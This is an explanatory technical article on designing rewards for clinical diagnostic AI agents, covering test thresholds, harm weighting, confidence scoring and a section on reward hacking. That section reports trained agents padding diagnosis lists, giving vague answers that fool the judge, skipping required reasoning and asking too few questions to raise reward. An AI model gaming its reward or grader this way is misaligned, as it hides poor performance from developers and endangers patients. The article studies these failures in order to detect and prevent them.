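In the two-disease example, the agent should stop once no remaining test is worth its price. After a positive CT scan, the chest X-ray can't change the answer, because dissection would still be more likely even if the X-ray were normal. Stopping before the scan would leave the agent with a 70% chance of being right, when a good test could raise it to 95%.

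A reward for the outcome alone may not teach this reliably. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), such a reward raised the overall value of an agent's decisions but lowered it on high-risk cases, though the test set had only two of these.

*Salus*, by Shuohao Gao and colleagues (2026), makes the decision to stop gathering evidence a separate step. One 7-billion-parameter model plays three roles under different instructions. The first lists the possible diseases, the second decides whether to seek more evidence or give a final diagnosis, and the third proposes tests if more evidence is needed. The program adds the results to the record and repeats the cycle. According to its Hugging Face model card, *Salus 7B*, the model is trained using GRPO with rewards that calibrate how much evidence it seeks, discourage premature closure and improve the differential diagnosis.

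This division makes sense because a single reward for the whole rollout assigns the same advantage to a good list of diseases and a bad decision to stop. With separate roles, a developer can correct the decision to stop without penalizing the list. But a reward that discourages stopping early needs to be balanced, for example by a penalty for each test, or the agent may keep ordering tests after the diagnosis is clear.

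On the complex cases in its own benchmark, Salus gave the right diagnosis first 83.64% of the time, compared with 80.30% for GPT-5.2 and 71.38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only Salus was trained specifically for this task, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the rewards for seeking evidence.

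## Weighing errors by harm and rewarding stated confidence

Nearly all the rewards described so far, including the one in the two-disease example, treat wrong answers as equally bad. An agent scores 0 whether it mistakes a heart attack for muscle pain or muscle pain for acid reflux. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical exam questions and rewarded orderly reasoning as well as right answers, but their reward has no term for harm either.

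### A 5% chance of a heart attack

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has chest pain after a day of moving furniture. The probability is 0.80 for muscle pain, 0.05 for a heart attack, and 0.15 for harmless causes such as acid reflux. If the agent earns 1 for a correct first diagnosis and 0 otherwise, it earns 0.80 on average by answering "muscle pain".

Suppose a blood test for heart damage is positive in 95% of patients with a heart attack and 10% of the others (these figures and the costs below are invented). After a positive result, the probability of a heart attack is 0.0475 / 0.1425 = 33%. Muscle pain is still more likely, at 56%, so the best guess doesn't change and the test adds nothing to the expected reward. With any penalty for testing, ordering the test lowers the expected reward. An agent trained this way would learn to send such patients home, including the one in twenty who is having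 a heart attack.

Now add three costs, on the same scale as the 1 point for a right diagnosis. Sending home a patient with a heart attack costs L, the test costs 0.2, and sending someone to hospital unnecessarily costs 1. A positive test sends the patient to hospital, whatever the leading diagnosis. If p is the probability of a heart attack, testing is better than sending the patient home when:

0.95 × p × L > 0.2 + 0.10 × (1 − p)

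The left side is the average harm the test prevents, and the right side is the combined penalty for the test and false alarms. Solving for p gives the threshold 0.3 / (0.95 × L + 0.1).

| Cost of a missed heart attack (L) | Testing pays if the probability is above | Best choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | Send home |
| 5 | 6.2% | Send home |
| 20 | 1.6% | Test |
| 100 | 0.3% | Test |

With L = 20, the average penalty for this woman is 1.0 if the agent sends her home, 0.95 if it sends her straight to hospital and about 0.35 if it tests first. If the probability that a patient needs hospital care is above about 37%, the agent should skip the test and send the patient to hospital. But the first diagnosis is 80% accurate whichever option the agent chooses, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the safe choice from the dangerous one.

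### The reward in ResidencyRL

Liévin and colleagues include harm directly in the reward for ResidencyRL. The reward is a quality score from 0 to 3 minus penalties of up to 3. For the quality score, an automated rater scores 26 items, nearly all from 1 to 5, and the program rescales these scores and combines them into six dimensions.

| Dimension | Most it can add | What the rater looks at |
|---|---|---|
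| Management | 1.00 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety and overall quality of the plan |
| Diagnosis | 0.67 | Whether the list includes the right disease and the dangerous alternatives |
| History-taking | 0.33 | Symptoms, medicines, exposures and social history |
| Communication | 0.33 | Rapport, gathering information, response to emotions |
| Documentation | 0.33 | Nine qualities of the clinical note |
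| Style | 0.33 | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending |

The rater is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which grades different groups of items in eight separate calls. Each call includes the true diagnosis and only the documents needed for that group. The same model wrote the scenarios and checked them for medical errors, so an error in its medical knowledge could go undetected through all three steps.

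In every scenario, the agent loses 3 points for a harmful recommendation, 2 for an invented finding, 2 for revealing the internal plan to the patient, and 1 for any other safety problem. The adversarial scenarios add four penalties. The agent loses 3 points for missing a red flag (a warning sign of a dangerous condition), 3 for recommending less urgent care than the case requires, 3 for doing something the scenario forbids, and 2 for omitting a mandatory question, such as one about suicide when the patient is depressed.

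These extra penalties apply to few training cases. The training mix was 83% ordinary consultations, 15% cases with a hidden fact and only 2% adversarial cases. In an ordinary consultation, leaving a heart attack off the list mainly lowers the diagnosis score. A drop from 5 to 4 subtracts 0.17 points, and a drop to 3 subtracts 0.33. The cap also weakens the penalties, because an agent that has already lost 3 points for a missed red flag loses nothing more for sending the patient home.

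The size of a penalty can also have little effect in GRPO, because the standard formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts have the same quality score, 2.5, and one of them misses a red flag. With a penalty of 3, the rewards are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −0.5, and the unsafe rollout gets an advantage of −1.73. With a penalty of 0.3, its advantage is the same. A larger penalty makes a difference when the unsafe rollout is otherwise better, since a small penalty might not outweigh its other points.

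### What ResidencyRL improved

Liévin and colleagues compared the trained agent with its base model on 200 new adversarial cases.

| Measure | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (4 or 5 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a mandatory question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took a forbidden action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Recommended care that wasn't urgent enough | 4.0% | 4.5% |

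The agent missed 31% fewer red flags but still missed them in nearly a third of the cases. It fell short of a good diagnosis score in 12% of consultations, so in at least 19.5% (39 of 200) it must have achieved a good diagnosis score but missed a red flag.

The measure in the last row didn't improve. Yet both agents recommended care that was urgent enough in about 95% of cases, even though they missed far more than 5% of red flags. They may often recommend urgent care as a general precaution, without having identified the danger.

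As with the ordinary cases, the rater and rubric from training produced all these figures, so the agent was evaluated on the same missed red flags it had been trained to avoid. The cases also come from the same generator. Liévin and colleagues therefore treat these results mainly as evidence that the agent learned to raise its reward.

Their blinded comparison is more independent. Board-certified physicians read pairs of consultations on 97 clinician-designed cases, without knowing which model produced which consultation. Both models ran in the same software, which developers had tuned for the base model. The physicians preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of cases and the base model in 10.3%.

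| What the physicians compared | Trained agent better | Tie | Base model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |

The trained agent won 90.7% of comparisons on the completeness of its information gathering, its largest advantage, and 66.0% on diagnostic assessment. The overall preference for it therefore probably reflects thoroughness more than safety, although the safety ratings also clearly favored it. On 300 cancer cases unlike anything in training, an automated rater found no significant difference in safety and triage.

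A separate automated rater also scored the 97 cases from 1 to 5, using criteria written for each case. It typically scored the trained agent 0.61 points above the base model where physicians preferred the trained agent, and still 0.31 points above it in the 12 cases where they did not. The scores partly distinguished better consultations from worse ones but overstated the improvement.

### Vetoes, weights and penalties for single steps

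ResidencyRL subtracts safety failures from the total. *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a safety failure override everything else. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) and *Baichuan-M3* (2026), from the Chinese developer Baichuan, describe weighted checklists (rubrics).

| Source | Who writes the criteria | What a safety failure does |
|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues | Developers, partly from published clinical rating scales | Subtracts 1 to 3 points, up to a total of 3 |
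| Lai and colleagues | Developers, as eight fixed dimensions | Replaces the reward for that turn with −1 |
| *Baichuan-M2* | Doctors choose and weight examples, and a trained model writes criteria for new cases | Lowers the score by the weight of the criterion |
| *Baichuan-M3* | A model drafts criteria, and doctors check those aimed at newly found weaknesses | Lowers the score, and can penalize the step where the failure occurred |

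Lai and colleagues score every turn of the conversation for safety, reasoning, accuracy, completeness, information gathering, agreement with expert standards, empathy and humility. The reward is normally a weighted sum of these scores. If all eight ran from 0 to 1 and had equal weight, a dangerous but otherwise perfect reply would receive 0.875. To prevent this, they set the reward for the turn to −1 if the safety score is below a threshold, and to −0.75 if the reply fails on reasoning or accuracy. The final diagnosis receives a separate reward of 1, 0.5 or 0.

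A veto stops an agent from offsetting a dangerous suggestion with kindness, but it gives a slightly risky suggestion and a potentially fatal one the same reward of −1 if both fall below the safety threshold. The agent therefore has no incentive to prefer the less dangerous one.

Training raised the diagnostic accuracy of Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent from 49% to 60% on MAQuE, a benchmark of simulated consultations. Without the turn-by-turn reward, accuracy reached 52% and empathy fell from 93.8 to 63.2. This comparison removed the veto together with all eight dimensions, so it doesn't show how much the veto alone helped.

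For *Baichuan-M2*, medical experts defined what to assess and a language model proposed criteria. Doctors then selected the suitable criteria for each case and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Their choices became training data for a model that writes criteria during reinforcement learning. On 100 cases, GPT-4.1 judged that the model's criteria agreed with the doctors' 92.7% of the time. But two criteria counted as agreeing if they assessed the same dimension, so one that requires telling the patient to call an ambulance could match one that requires only a vague reminder to seek help if things get worse. The check also doesn't show whether the model chose suitable weights, which determine how much a dangerous mistake affects the reward.

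*Baichuan-M3* gives the formula that turns the weights into a reward. The program adds the weights of all criteria that the response meets, where meeting a negative criterion means committing the error. It then rescales the sum to a range from 0 to 1. Suppose the woman with chest pain has a short rubric:

- +10 for the right diagnosis
- +5 for asking whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw
- +5 for clear advice
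- −10 for sending her home without checking for a heart attack

The reward is (sum + 10) / 30. A response that meets the first three criteria but sends her home unchecked gets (10 + 5 + 5 − 10 + 10) / 30 = 0.67. A safe response with the wrong diagnosis but good questions and advice also gets 0.67. If the rubric had twenty more criteria worth +5 each, the dangerous error would lower the reward by only 10 / 130, or 0.08. A longer rubric therefore reduces the effect of a safety penalty unless the penalty grows with the number of criteria.

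*Baichuan-M2* subtracts the group's average from each score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a heavier penalty produces a larger update even when nothing else differs.

*Baichuan-M3* adds a second kind of penalty for consultations. A checker looks at each exchange for problems such as redundancy or a safety risk, and the program multiplies the reward for that exchange by a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a consultation has a reward of 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A faultless exchange gets an advantage of (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.1 = +2. A mild fault with a factor of 0.9 lowers the advantage to +1.2, and a severe fault with a factor of 0.1 lowers it to −5.2. The agent can then unlearn a dangerous reply without unlearning the good questions around it.

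Baichuan tested the resulting model on ScanBench, its own benchmark of 303 cases. The model scored 74.9 for its questions to patients, compared with 62.5 for GPT-5.2. For recognizing dangerous conditions, it scored 75.8 and experienced hospital physicians scored 40.1. These scores measure how much the questioner covers of a checklist with about 29 items per case. An experienced doctor who asks a few well-chosen questions would do poorly on it, so the physicians' low score doesn't mean they would have missed most emergencies. The test also resembles the model's training, which rewarded it for meeting lists of criteria.

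### Why an agent should report its confidence

A clinician who knew that the woman's risk of a heart attack was 5% could apply the testing threshold directly. But a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one gives the agent no reason to state such a probability honestly. If the agent is right with probability p and states confidence q, its average reward is p whatever the value of q, so it loses no reward by claiming 100%.

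A reward of q for a right diagnosis and 1 − q for a wrong one doesn't help. The average reward, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), is linear in q, so the agent does best by claiming certainty whenever p is above one half.

The Brier score solves this by squaring the error. As a reward, it is 1 − (1 − q)² if the diagnosis is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. The average is:

expected reward = 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

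Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when q = p. An agent that is right 80% of the time therefore gets the highest reward on average by stating 80% confidence. The logarithmic score, which is ln(q) for a right diagnosis and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, has the same property.

| Stated confidence when p = 0.80 | 0-or-1 reward | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
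| 50% | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.93 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for unlikely emergencies. Suppose the agent must also state the probability of a heart attack, and it says 0.1% when the true figure is 5%. On average, this lowers the Brier reward by 0.049², or 0.0024, and the logarithmic reward by about 0.15. The average Brier reward is still highest when the agent states the true probability, but the incentive to do so is tiny for the low probabilities that matter in ruling out a heart attack.

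GRPO can also distort either score. Suppose all four rollouts name the same disease, with an 80% chance of being right, and two state a confidence of 75% and two 85%. If the diagnosis is right, the Brier score slightly favors 85%. If it is wrong, the score favors 75% by four times as much, so the two effects balance over many similar patients. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the favored rollouts +1 and the others −1 in both cases. The higher confidence then gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the other 20%, so training pushes the agent toward overconfidence. Subtracting the average without dividing, as *Baichuan-M2* and Dr. GRPO do, preserves the balance.

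### Confidence and test costs in LA-CDM

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* describes LA-CDM, a system that combines a confidence reward with a charge for tests. One 7-billion-parameter model plays two roles. The hypothesis agent names the likeliest disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads this and either orders a test or gives the final diagnosis. Training alternates between three objectives, which was more stable than pursuing all of them at once:

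1. **Accurate hypotheses.** Supervised fine-tuning teaches the hypothesis agent to name the right disease from whatever results are available so far.
2. **Honest confidence.** GRPO trains the same agent with the logarithmic score.
3. **Efficient decisions.** GRPO rewards the decision agent for a right diagnosis, penalizes a wrong one and subtracts the cost of each test.

The data cover 2,400 MIMIC patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases.

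| System | Appendicitis | Inflamed gallbladder | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis | Average accuracy | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.5% | 55.1% | 72.0% | 57.5% | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Trained, tests free | 93.5% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 72.3% | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Trained, tests charged | 93.1% | 83.6% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Separate model with all results | 98.4% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 92.8% | $3,793 |

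Charging the agent for tests cut costs by about 9%, but accuracy on diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) was 7 points lower, possibly by chance. Average accuracy alone would hide such a loss. The reward also counts every wrong diagnosis equally, so it wouldn't correct the loss even if diverticulitis were the most dangerous disease.

The confidence ratings became more accurate. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.069 to 0.037. The overconfidence that GRPO can cause in theory evidently didn't dominate here. But the average gap can be small even when the ratings for a particular disease are far off. The rating also covers only the leading hypothesis. For the woman with chest pain, the model could correctly state 80% confidence in muscle pain without reporting the 5% chance of a heart attack.

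### Who sets the harm weights

Saying that a missed heart attack is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital is a value judgment that no experiment can confirm. In these systems, developers and doctors make such judgments, some of which are debatable. For example, ResidencyRL penalizes inventing a detail of the patient's history as heavily as not asking a depressed patient about suicide.

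The weights also determine how cautious the agent becomes. In ResidencyRL's adversarial cases, the agent loses 3 points for recommending too little urgency. Recommending too much urgency mainly lowers the urgency score, which is worth at most 0.2 points. If these were the only effects, the agent would maximize its reward by sending a patient to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency exceeded about 6%. Recommending too much urgency would probably also lower the score for the overall plan, which raises this threshold somewhat. In ordinary cases, which lack the 3-point penalty, the two errors lower the reward by about the same amount.

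The results can hide a tendency to escalate too often. On the clinician-designed cases, Liévin and colleagues' safety rater counts an unnecessary referral to the emergency department as safe and gives it 4 or 5 points out of 5. This is consistent because the rater measures harm separately from efficiency, but an agent that sent everyone to hospital could score very well. Other ratings do discourage unnecessary escalation. For example, one published criterion credits the agent for not recommending urgent care for chronic symptoms. The share of ordinary consultations with a good urgency score also rose from 93.5% to 98.5%, so there is no sign that the trained agent escalated indiscriminately.

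Asking too many questions before acting can also be harmful. In one of their cases, a patient had a transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The base model advised emergency care almost immediately, then invented a medical history for its notes. The trained agent first spent about ten turns asking about risk factors. Liévin and colleagues judge that this didn't meaningfully delay care, but their simulation didn't include the risk of a stroke during questioning.

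*Baichuan-M3* warns that strict penalties for false statements can make a model give short, overly cautious answers. For health advice, it therefore phases in the penalty as the rubric score improves, from almost nothing at 0.75 to nearly full strength at 0.95. This keeps a weak model from learning to say nothing, but between those scores, a higher rubric score can lower the total reward. If a fifth of the claims in an answer are false, raising the rubric score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total reward from about 0.78 to 0.72. Delaying the penalty would be hard to justify for dangerous errors.

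It might be better to train the agent to state honest probabilities for the dangerous diseases as well as the likely one, and to apply the harm weights afterward. A hospital or a patient could then change the weights without retraining the agent. For someone who lives three hours from the nearest hospital, an unnecessary trip might be weighted 5 instead of 1. With L = 20, this raises the threshold for the blood test from 1.6% to 3.6%. The agent would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk, and LA-CDM's scale from 0 to 10 is much too coarse to express this difference.

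## How reward can rise while diagnosis gets worse

GRPO is good at raising the reward, so a developer should expect a rising curve whether or not the agent is getting better at diagnosis. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. A reward can rise without better diagnosis for three reasons:

- The reward measures the wrong thing. In Deep-DxSearch, the matching term counts twice, so finding a similar patient can earn more than naming the right disease. A better judge wouldn't help, because the program computes the reward exactly as its designers wrote it.
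- The agent can fool the judge. If the reference diagnosis is follicular lymphoma and the judge accepts "lymphoma", the agent learns to stay vague.
- The average hides rare, dangerous cases. Suppose 58 ordinary patients and two emergencies make up a test set. If the agent's score rises by 0.02 on each ordinary patient and falls by 0.5 on each emergency, the average still goes up.

### Simulated patients with a known best policy

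For real patients, nobody knows the ideal work-up, so it's hard to tell a shortcut from good judgment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented patients. The agent's three tasks are to decide whether to renew a prescription, how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain, and how strongly to thin the blood of someone at risk of both clots and bleeding.

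Each patient has a hidden level of risk and a set of yes-or-no findings, such as a raised troponin. The agent asks for findings one at a time and then commits to an action:

reward = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

Murphy and Saenz set the values and all the probabilities themselves, so they could calculate the best possible policy, including which finding to request next and when to stop. In the diagnostic task (chest or abdominal pain), this policy requests an average of 3.9 findings per patient.

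They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, using GRPO with two different rewards. One was the reward above, which gives no separate credit for a useful question. The other added credit for reducing uncertainty about the patient's risk:

training reward = reward + λ × (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the risk levels, given the findings so far. Murphy and Saenz define the credit question by question, but the credits for a rollout add up to this difference. GRPO therefore still receives one number per rollout, which doesn't show which question earned the credit, though it can favor rollouts that leave less uncertainty. Murphy and Saenz left the credit out of the score when testing both agents, so an agent couldn't score well just by collecting it.

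### More reward from fewer questions

The diagnostic test set had 60 new patients, of whom 2 were at high risk, 35 at moderate risk and 23 at low risk. In the table, an agent solves a case if at least one of twelve attempts earns a reward within 0.03 of the best policy's. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Agent | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | High-risk cases solved | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions per case |
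|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 1 of 2 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 1, 1 and 0 of 2 | 38% ± 18 | 1.8 |
| With credit for reducing uncertainty | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 1, 1 and 1 of 2 | 67% ± 10 | 2.1 |

Training on the outcome alone raised the average reward by 0.034. More than half of that gain, 0.02, came from the agent asking roughly 0.7 fewer questions per case. In one emergency case, the best policy gathers four findings, starts emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The most common rollout of an agent trained on the outcome alone asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and earned 0.17.

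The result for high-risk patients is weak evidence by itself, because the difference in solved cases is one case that the untrained model could solve and one outcome-only run could not. The moderate-risk result is more convincing, because the credit raised solved cases from about 13 to about 23 out of 35. But even with the credit, the agent asked only about half as many questions as the best policy, and only 1.1 to 1.5 on high-risk cases.

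The pattern was clearer in the prescription task, where seven of the 60 cases were high-risk. Murphy and Saenz first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model a careful procedure, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Prescription task | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
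| Then outcome reward only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then outcome reward with credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning produced a higher average than fine-tuning but did worse on high-risk cases than the untrained model. The credit delayed this decline but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the agent trained with the credit still earned 0.205 on high-risk cases, while the agent trained without it had already fallen to −0.007. All three trained agents solved 100% of the high-risk cases, but one good attempt out of twelve was enough for a case to count as solved, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the decline.

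A fine-tuned model can also have a positive average reward but do badly on a small group of patients. Murphy and Saenz fine-tuned a model for the diagnostic task on data with 70% of the high-risk examples removed. Its average reward was 0.337 across 200 patients but −0.285 across the 14 at high risk. Reinforcement learning with the credit then raised the high-risk reward to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases solved fell from 100% to 14%. The agent avoided the worst decisions more often but rarely made the best ones. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the fine-tuned model never chose emergency treatment, and GRPO can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries.

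### The cost of asking more

Murphy and Saenz also tried training the two skills separately. In one phase, the agent could only gather findings, and it earned a reward if they made the patient's risk clear. In the other, it chose an action based on those findings. At its best checkpoint, this agent solved both high-risk diagnostic cases and earned a reward of 0.248 on them. But it kept asking questions after it should have stopped, averaging 4.4 per case, and it solved only 1 of 23 low-risk cases, down from 11 for the untrained model.

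By the end of training, the high-risk reward was back to 0.158, but the agent was still asking extra questions, at 5.0 per case. The best checkpoint's result may also have been partly luck, since Murphy and Saenz chose that checkpoint using the same 60 patients on whom they report the result, and they ran this method only once.

The blood-thinning experiments varied λ, the weight on the credit for reducing uncertainty. A typical useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33, so at λ = 0.1 it earns a credit of 0.033, slightly more than the 0.03 penalty for asking it.

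| λ | Credit for a useful question | Questions per case | Share of rollouts with one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

The best policy asks about 2.8 questions. With λ = 0.1, the agent asks nearly that many, but its average reward is still lower than the untrained model's −0.022. An agent can evidently ask the right number of questions and still do poorly if it asks the wrong ones or misreads the answers.

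Results for a high-risk group can mislead too. At λ = 0.03, the reward for patients at high risk of clots rose from 0.396 to 0.825, the best result in the task, although the agent asked only one question in most rollouts. It had probably learned to treat aggressively by default, which suits these patients. The average reward for the other 54 patients fell by about 0.03.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to real diagnosis. The patients are synthetic, their answers are never vague or mistaken, and no clinician checked the values of the actions. The experiments used one small model, and only the main diagnostic comparison had more than one run. The penalty for each question also matters. DiagAgent's reward has no such penalty, and reinforcement learning made the smallest DiagAgent order more tests than its prompted base model. Murphy and Saenz show that an outcome reward with a penalty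 for questions can teach premature closure, but not how often this happens.

### Padded lists and vague diagnoses

Hua and colleagues found that their pathology agent exploited the judge in two ways. It added rare diseases to the list for every case, because each is occasionally right and, under their rank-sensitive reward, an extra entry at the bottom lowers the reward only slightly. Some of its entries were impossible, such as a cancer of an organ the patient doesn't have. The agent also gave broad categories that the judge accepted as matches.

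To stop this, they rewrote the judge's instructions and added a penalty of 0.3. The judge flags a list if any entry does one of the following:

- It clearly contradicts the reference diagnosis, for example testicular cancer when the reference is ovarian cancer.
- It names a disease that doesn't exist.
- It fits most of the known wrong diagnoses from the original case report, which serve as anchors against vague answers.

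A flagged list also counts as a miss, so a single bad entry can lower the agent's reward from 0.71 to −0.30 when it lists five diseases with the right one first. This strongly deters bad entries, but it could also punish a reasonable list that the judge flags by mistake. A good differential diagnosis always contains diseases that can't all be true, and the judge has to distinguish these from real contradictions.

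The contradiction check can also miss diagnoses that conflict with the patient's history, because the judge receives the reference diagnosis and the agent's list but not the history. If a woman has lymphoma and the agent lists prostate cancer, nothing in the judge's input shows that the patient is a woman.

Hua and colleagues did not measure whether the penalty or the new instructions worked. Their ablations vary the rank-sensitive reward and the simulator, but none removes the penalty. Hua and colleagues also don't report how common padded or vague lists were before and after the change.

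Their published rollouts suggest that some padding remained. For the woman with Kaposi sarcoma on her eyelid, eight of the ten diagnoses on the trained agent's first list begin with "metastatic". One is "metastatic tumor", and another is "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is benign and doesn't spread. In another case, the agent lists four cancers and then repeats each with "metastatic" in front.

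The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Among the nine models compared, the trained agent ranked first at including the reference diagnosis in its first list (64.8%) but sixth on the final diagnosis (38.2%). Its small size probably explains part of the difference, since most of the models that beat it were at least four times larger. Reinforcement learning did help overall, as a fine-tuned model of the same size reached only 49.6% and 30.1%. But the first list improved more than the final diagnosis, as one would expect if the agent had partly learned to cover more possibilities.

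### Skipped reasoning and format tricks

An agent can also get the right answer without showing its reasoning as instructed. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied this with multiple-choice medical exam questions. They told two 3-billion-parameter models to put their reasoning in a marked block and then choose an option, but the models sometimes wrote only the answer in the block or put the reasoning elsewhere.

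The basic reward was 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. Bin Tarek and Beheshti added two penalties, one for a reasoning block close in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is" and one for too many words before the block. They tested the models on 200 questions from the training benchmark's test set and 200 health questions from a different benchmark.

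| Model | Accuracy, same benchmark | Rule-breaking, same benchmark | Accuracy, other benchmark | Rule-breaking, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
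| Qwen2.5, trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. For Llama, they roughly halved rule-breaking on the familiar benchmark, but on the other benchmark the version trained with penalties broke the rules most often and was the least accurate. Its differences from the version without penalties are small enough that they could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the benefit didn't carry over.

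The same program detected rule-breaking and assigned the penalties, so a model could lower its measured rate of rule-breaking by adding filler to the reasoning block until the block no longer resembled "the correct answer is". Neither penalty checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti also had two other language models grade 50 of Llama's answers for accuracy. The correlation between the two graders' scores was 0.62 for the version trained without penalties and 0.31 for the version trained with them. With so few answers, the drop is only borderline evidence of a real change. Falling agreement is still a useful warning sign, because it can mean that the agent has started to write answers that score well with some graders but not others.

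### Work-ups that turn into monologues

Agents that use tools over many turns can stop using them. In *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents*, Jeong (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in a simulated environment with 135 clinical tools. With plain GRPO, accuracy rose from 52.6% to a peak of 62.0%, but response length fluctuated between 7,700 and 10,800 tokens.

Jeong then tried to stabilize training by having the agent learn to imitate the predictions of a teacher, which was a copy of the agent. This failed several times before it worked.

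| Version | Accuracy | Turns per case | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher periodically reset to match the agent | Fell from 56.9% to 49.3% | Fell from 7.65 to 5.52 | Not reported |
| Teacher updated gradually | Rose from 52.6% to 53.8% | Fell from 7.82 to 6.23 | Not reported |
| Same, but the teacher knows whether the rollout was right | Fell from 54.5% to 49.0% | Not reported | 91.7% of responses hit the limit |
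| Same, with a reward that favors short responses | Rose from 52.6% to 61.1% | Steady at 7.0 to 7.4 | 5,700 to 9,300 tokens |

In the second version, accuracy rose slightly while the agent took fewer turns, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have thought training was going well. Jeong describes this as a collapse into a single long monologue, in which the agent writes more text to make up for the tools it no longer uses. This probably happens because the reward comes only at the end, so the agent gets no specific credit for a useful tool call. "Collapse" seems a little strong for a fall from about eight turns to six. The falling turn counts also come from versions with a teacher, so they are weak evidence about plain GRPO. Only 25 of the 307 validation tasks were clinical diagnosis.

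Rewarding short responses could also teach the agent to give up early on hard cases. Under Jeong's formula, a short wrong answer loses less than a long wrong one, so if every rollout of a case is wrong, GRPO reinforces the shortest. The steady number of turns suggests that the agent didn't learn to give up early here.

Training can also fail suddenly. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO training of multi-turn agents outside medicine often collapsed abruptly, and that several changes to the algorithm didn't prevent it. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues) describes a less visible failure, in which agents fall back on templates that look varied but don't depend on the input. Entropy, a common measure of variety in the text, can stay stable while this happens. A diagnostic agent might, for example, write a fluent paragraph weighing cardiac and pulmonary causes that would suit almost any patient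 with chest pain. A developer could test for this by removing names and ages from the reasoning and asking another model to match each paragraph to its patient.

### How to monitor training

A developer can log most of the warning signs automatically at every checkpoint.

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Each reward term separately | The total rises but the diagnosis term doesn't |
| Questions and tests per case, and the share of cases with one or none | They fall while the reward rises |
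| Length of the differential diagnosis, and how often each disease appears | A rare disease appears in far more lists than it should |
| Length of responses, and the share that hit the limit | Steady growth |
| Format errors and empty reasoning | Any lasting increase |
| Match between the reasoning and the patient | Another model can't tell which patient the reasoning is about |

Other checks take more work. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, but nobody has established that they are the right ones.

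1. Set aside monitoring cases before training starts, including at least 100 high-risk ones. If the agent misses 20 of 100 emergencies, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. If it misses 3 of 14, the rate could be anywhere from 8% to 48%. Keep these cases separate from the final test set, because choosing the best checkpoint on the test set makes the result look better than it is.

2. Score the same answers with a judge that played no part in training, preferably from a different model family. If the training judge's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 65% and the other judge's stays near 50%, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the training judge. Have physicians label some of the answers on which the two judges disagree, since either judge could be wrong.

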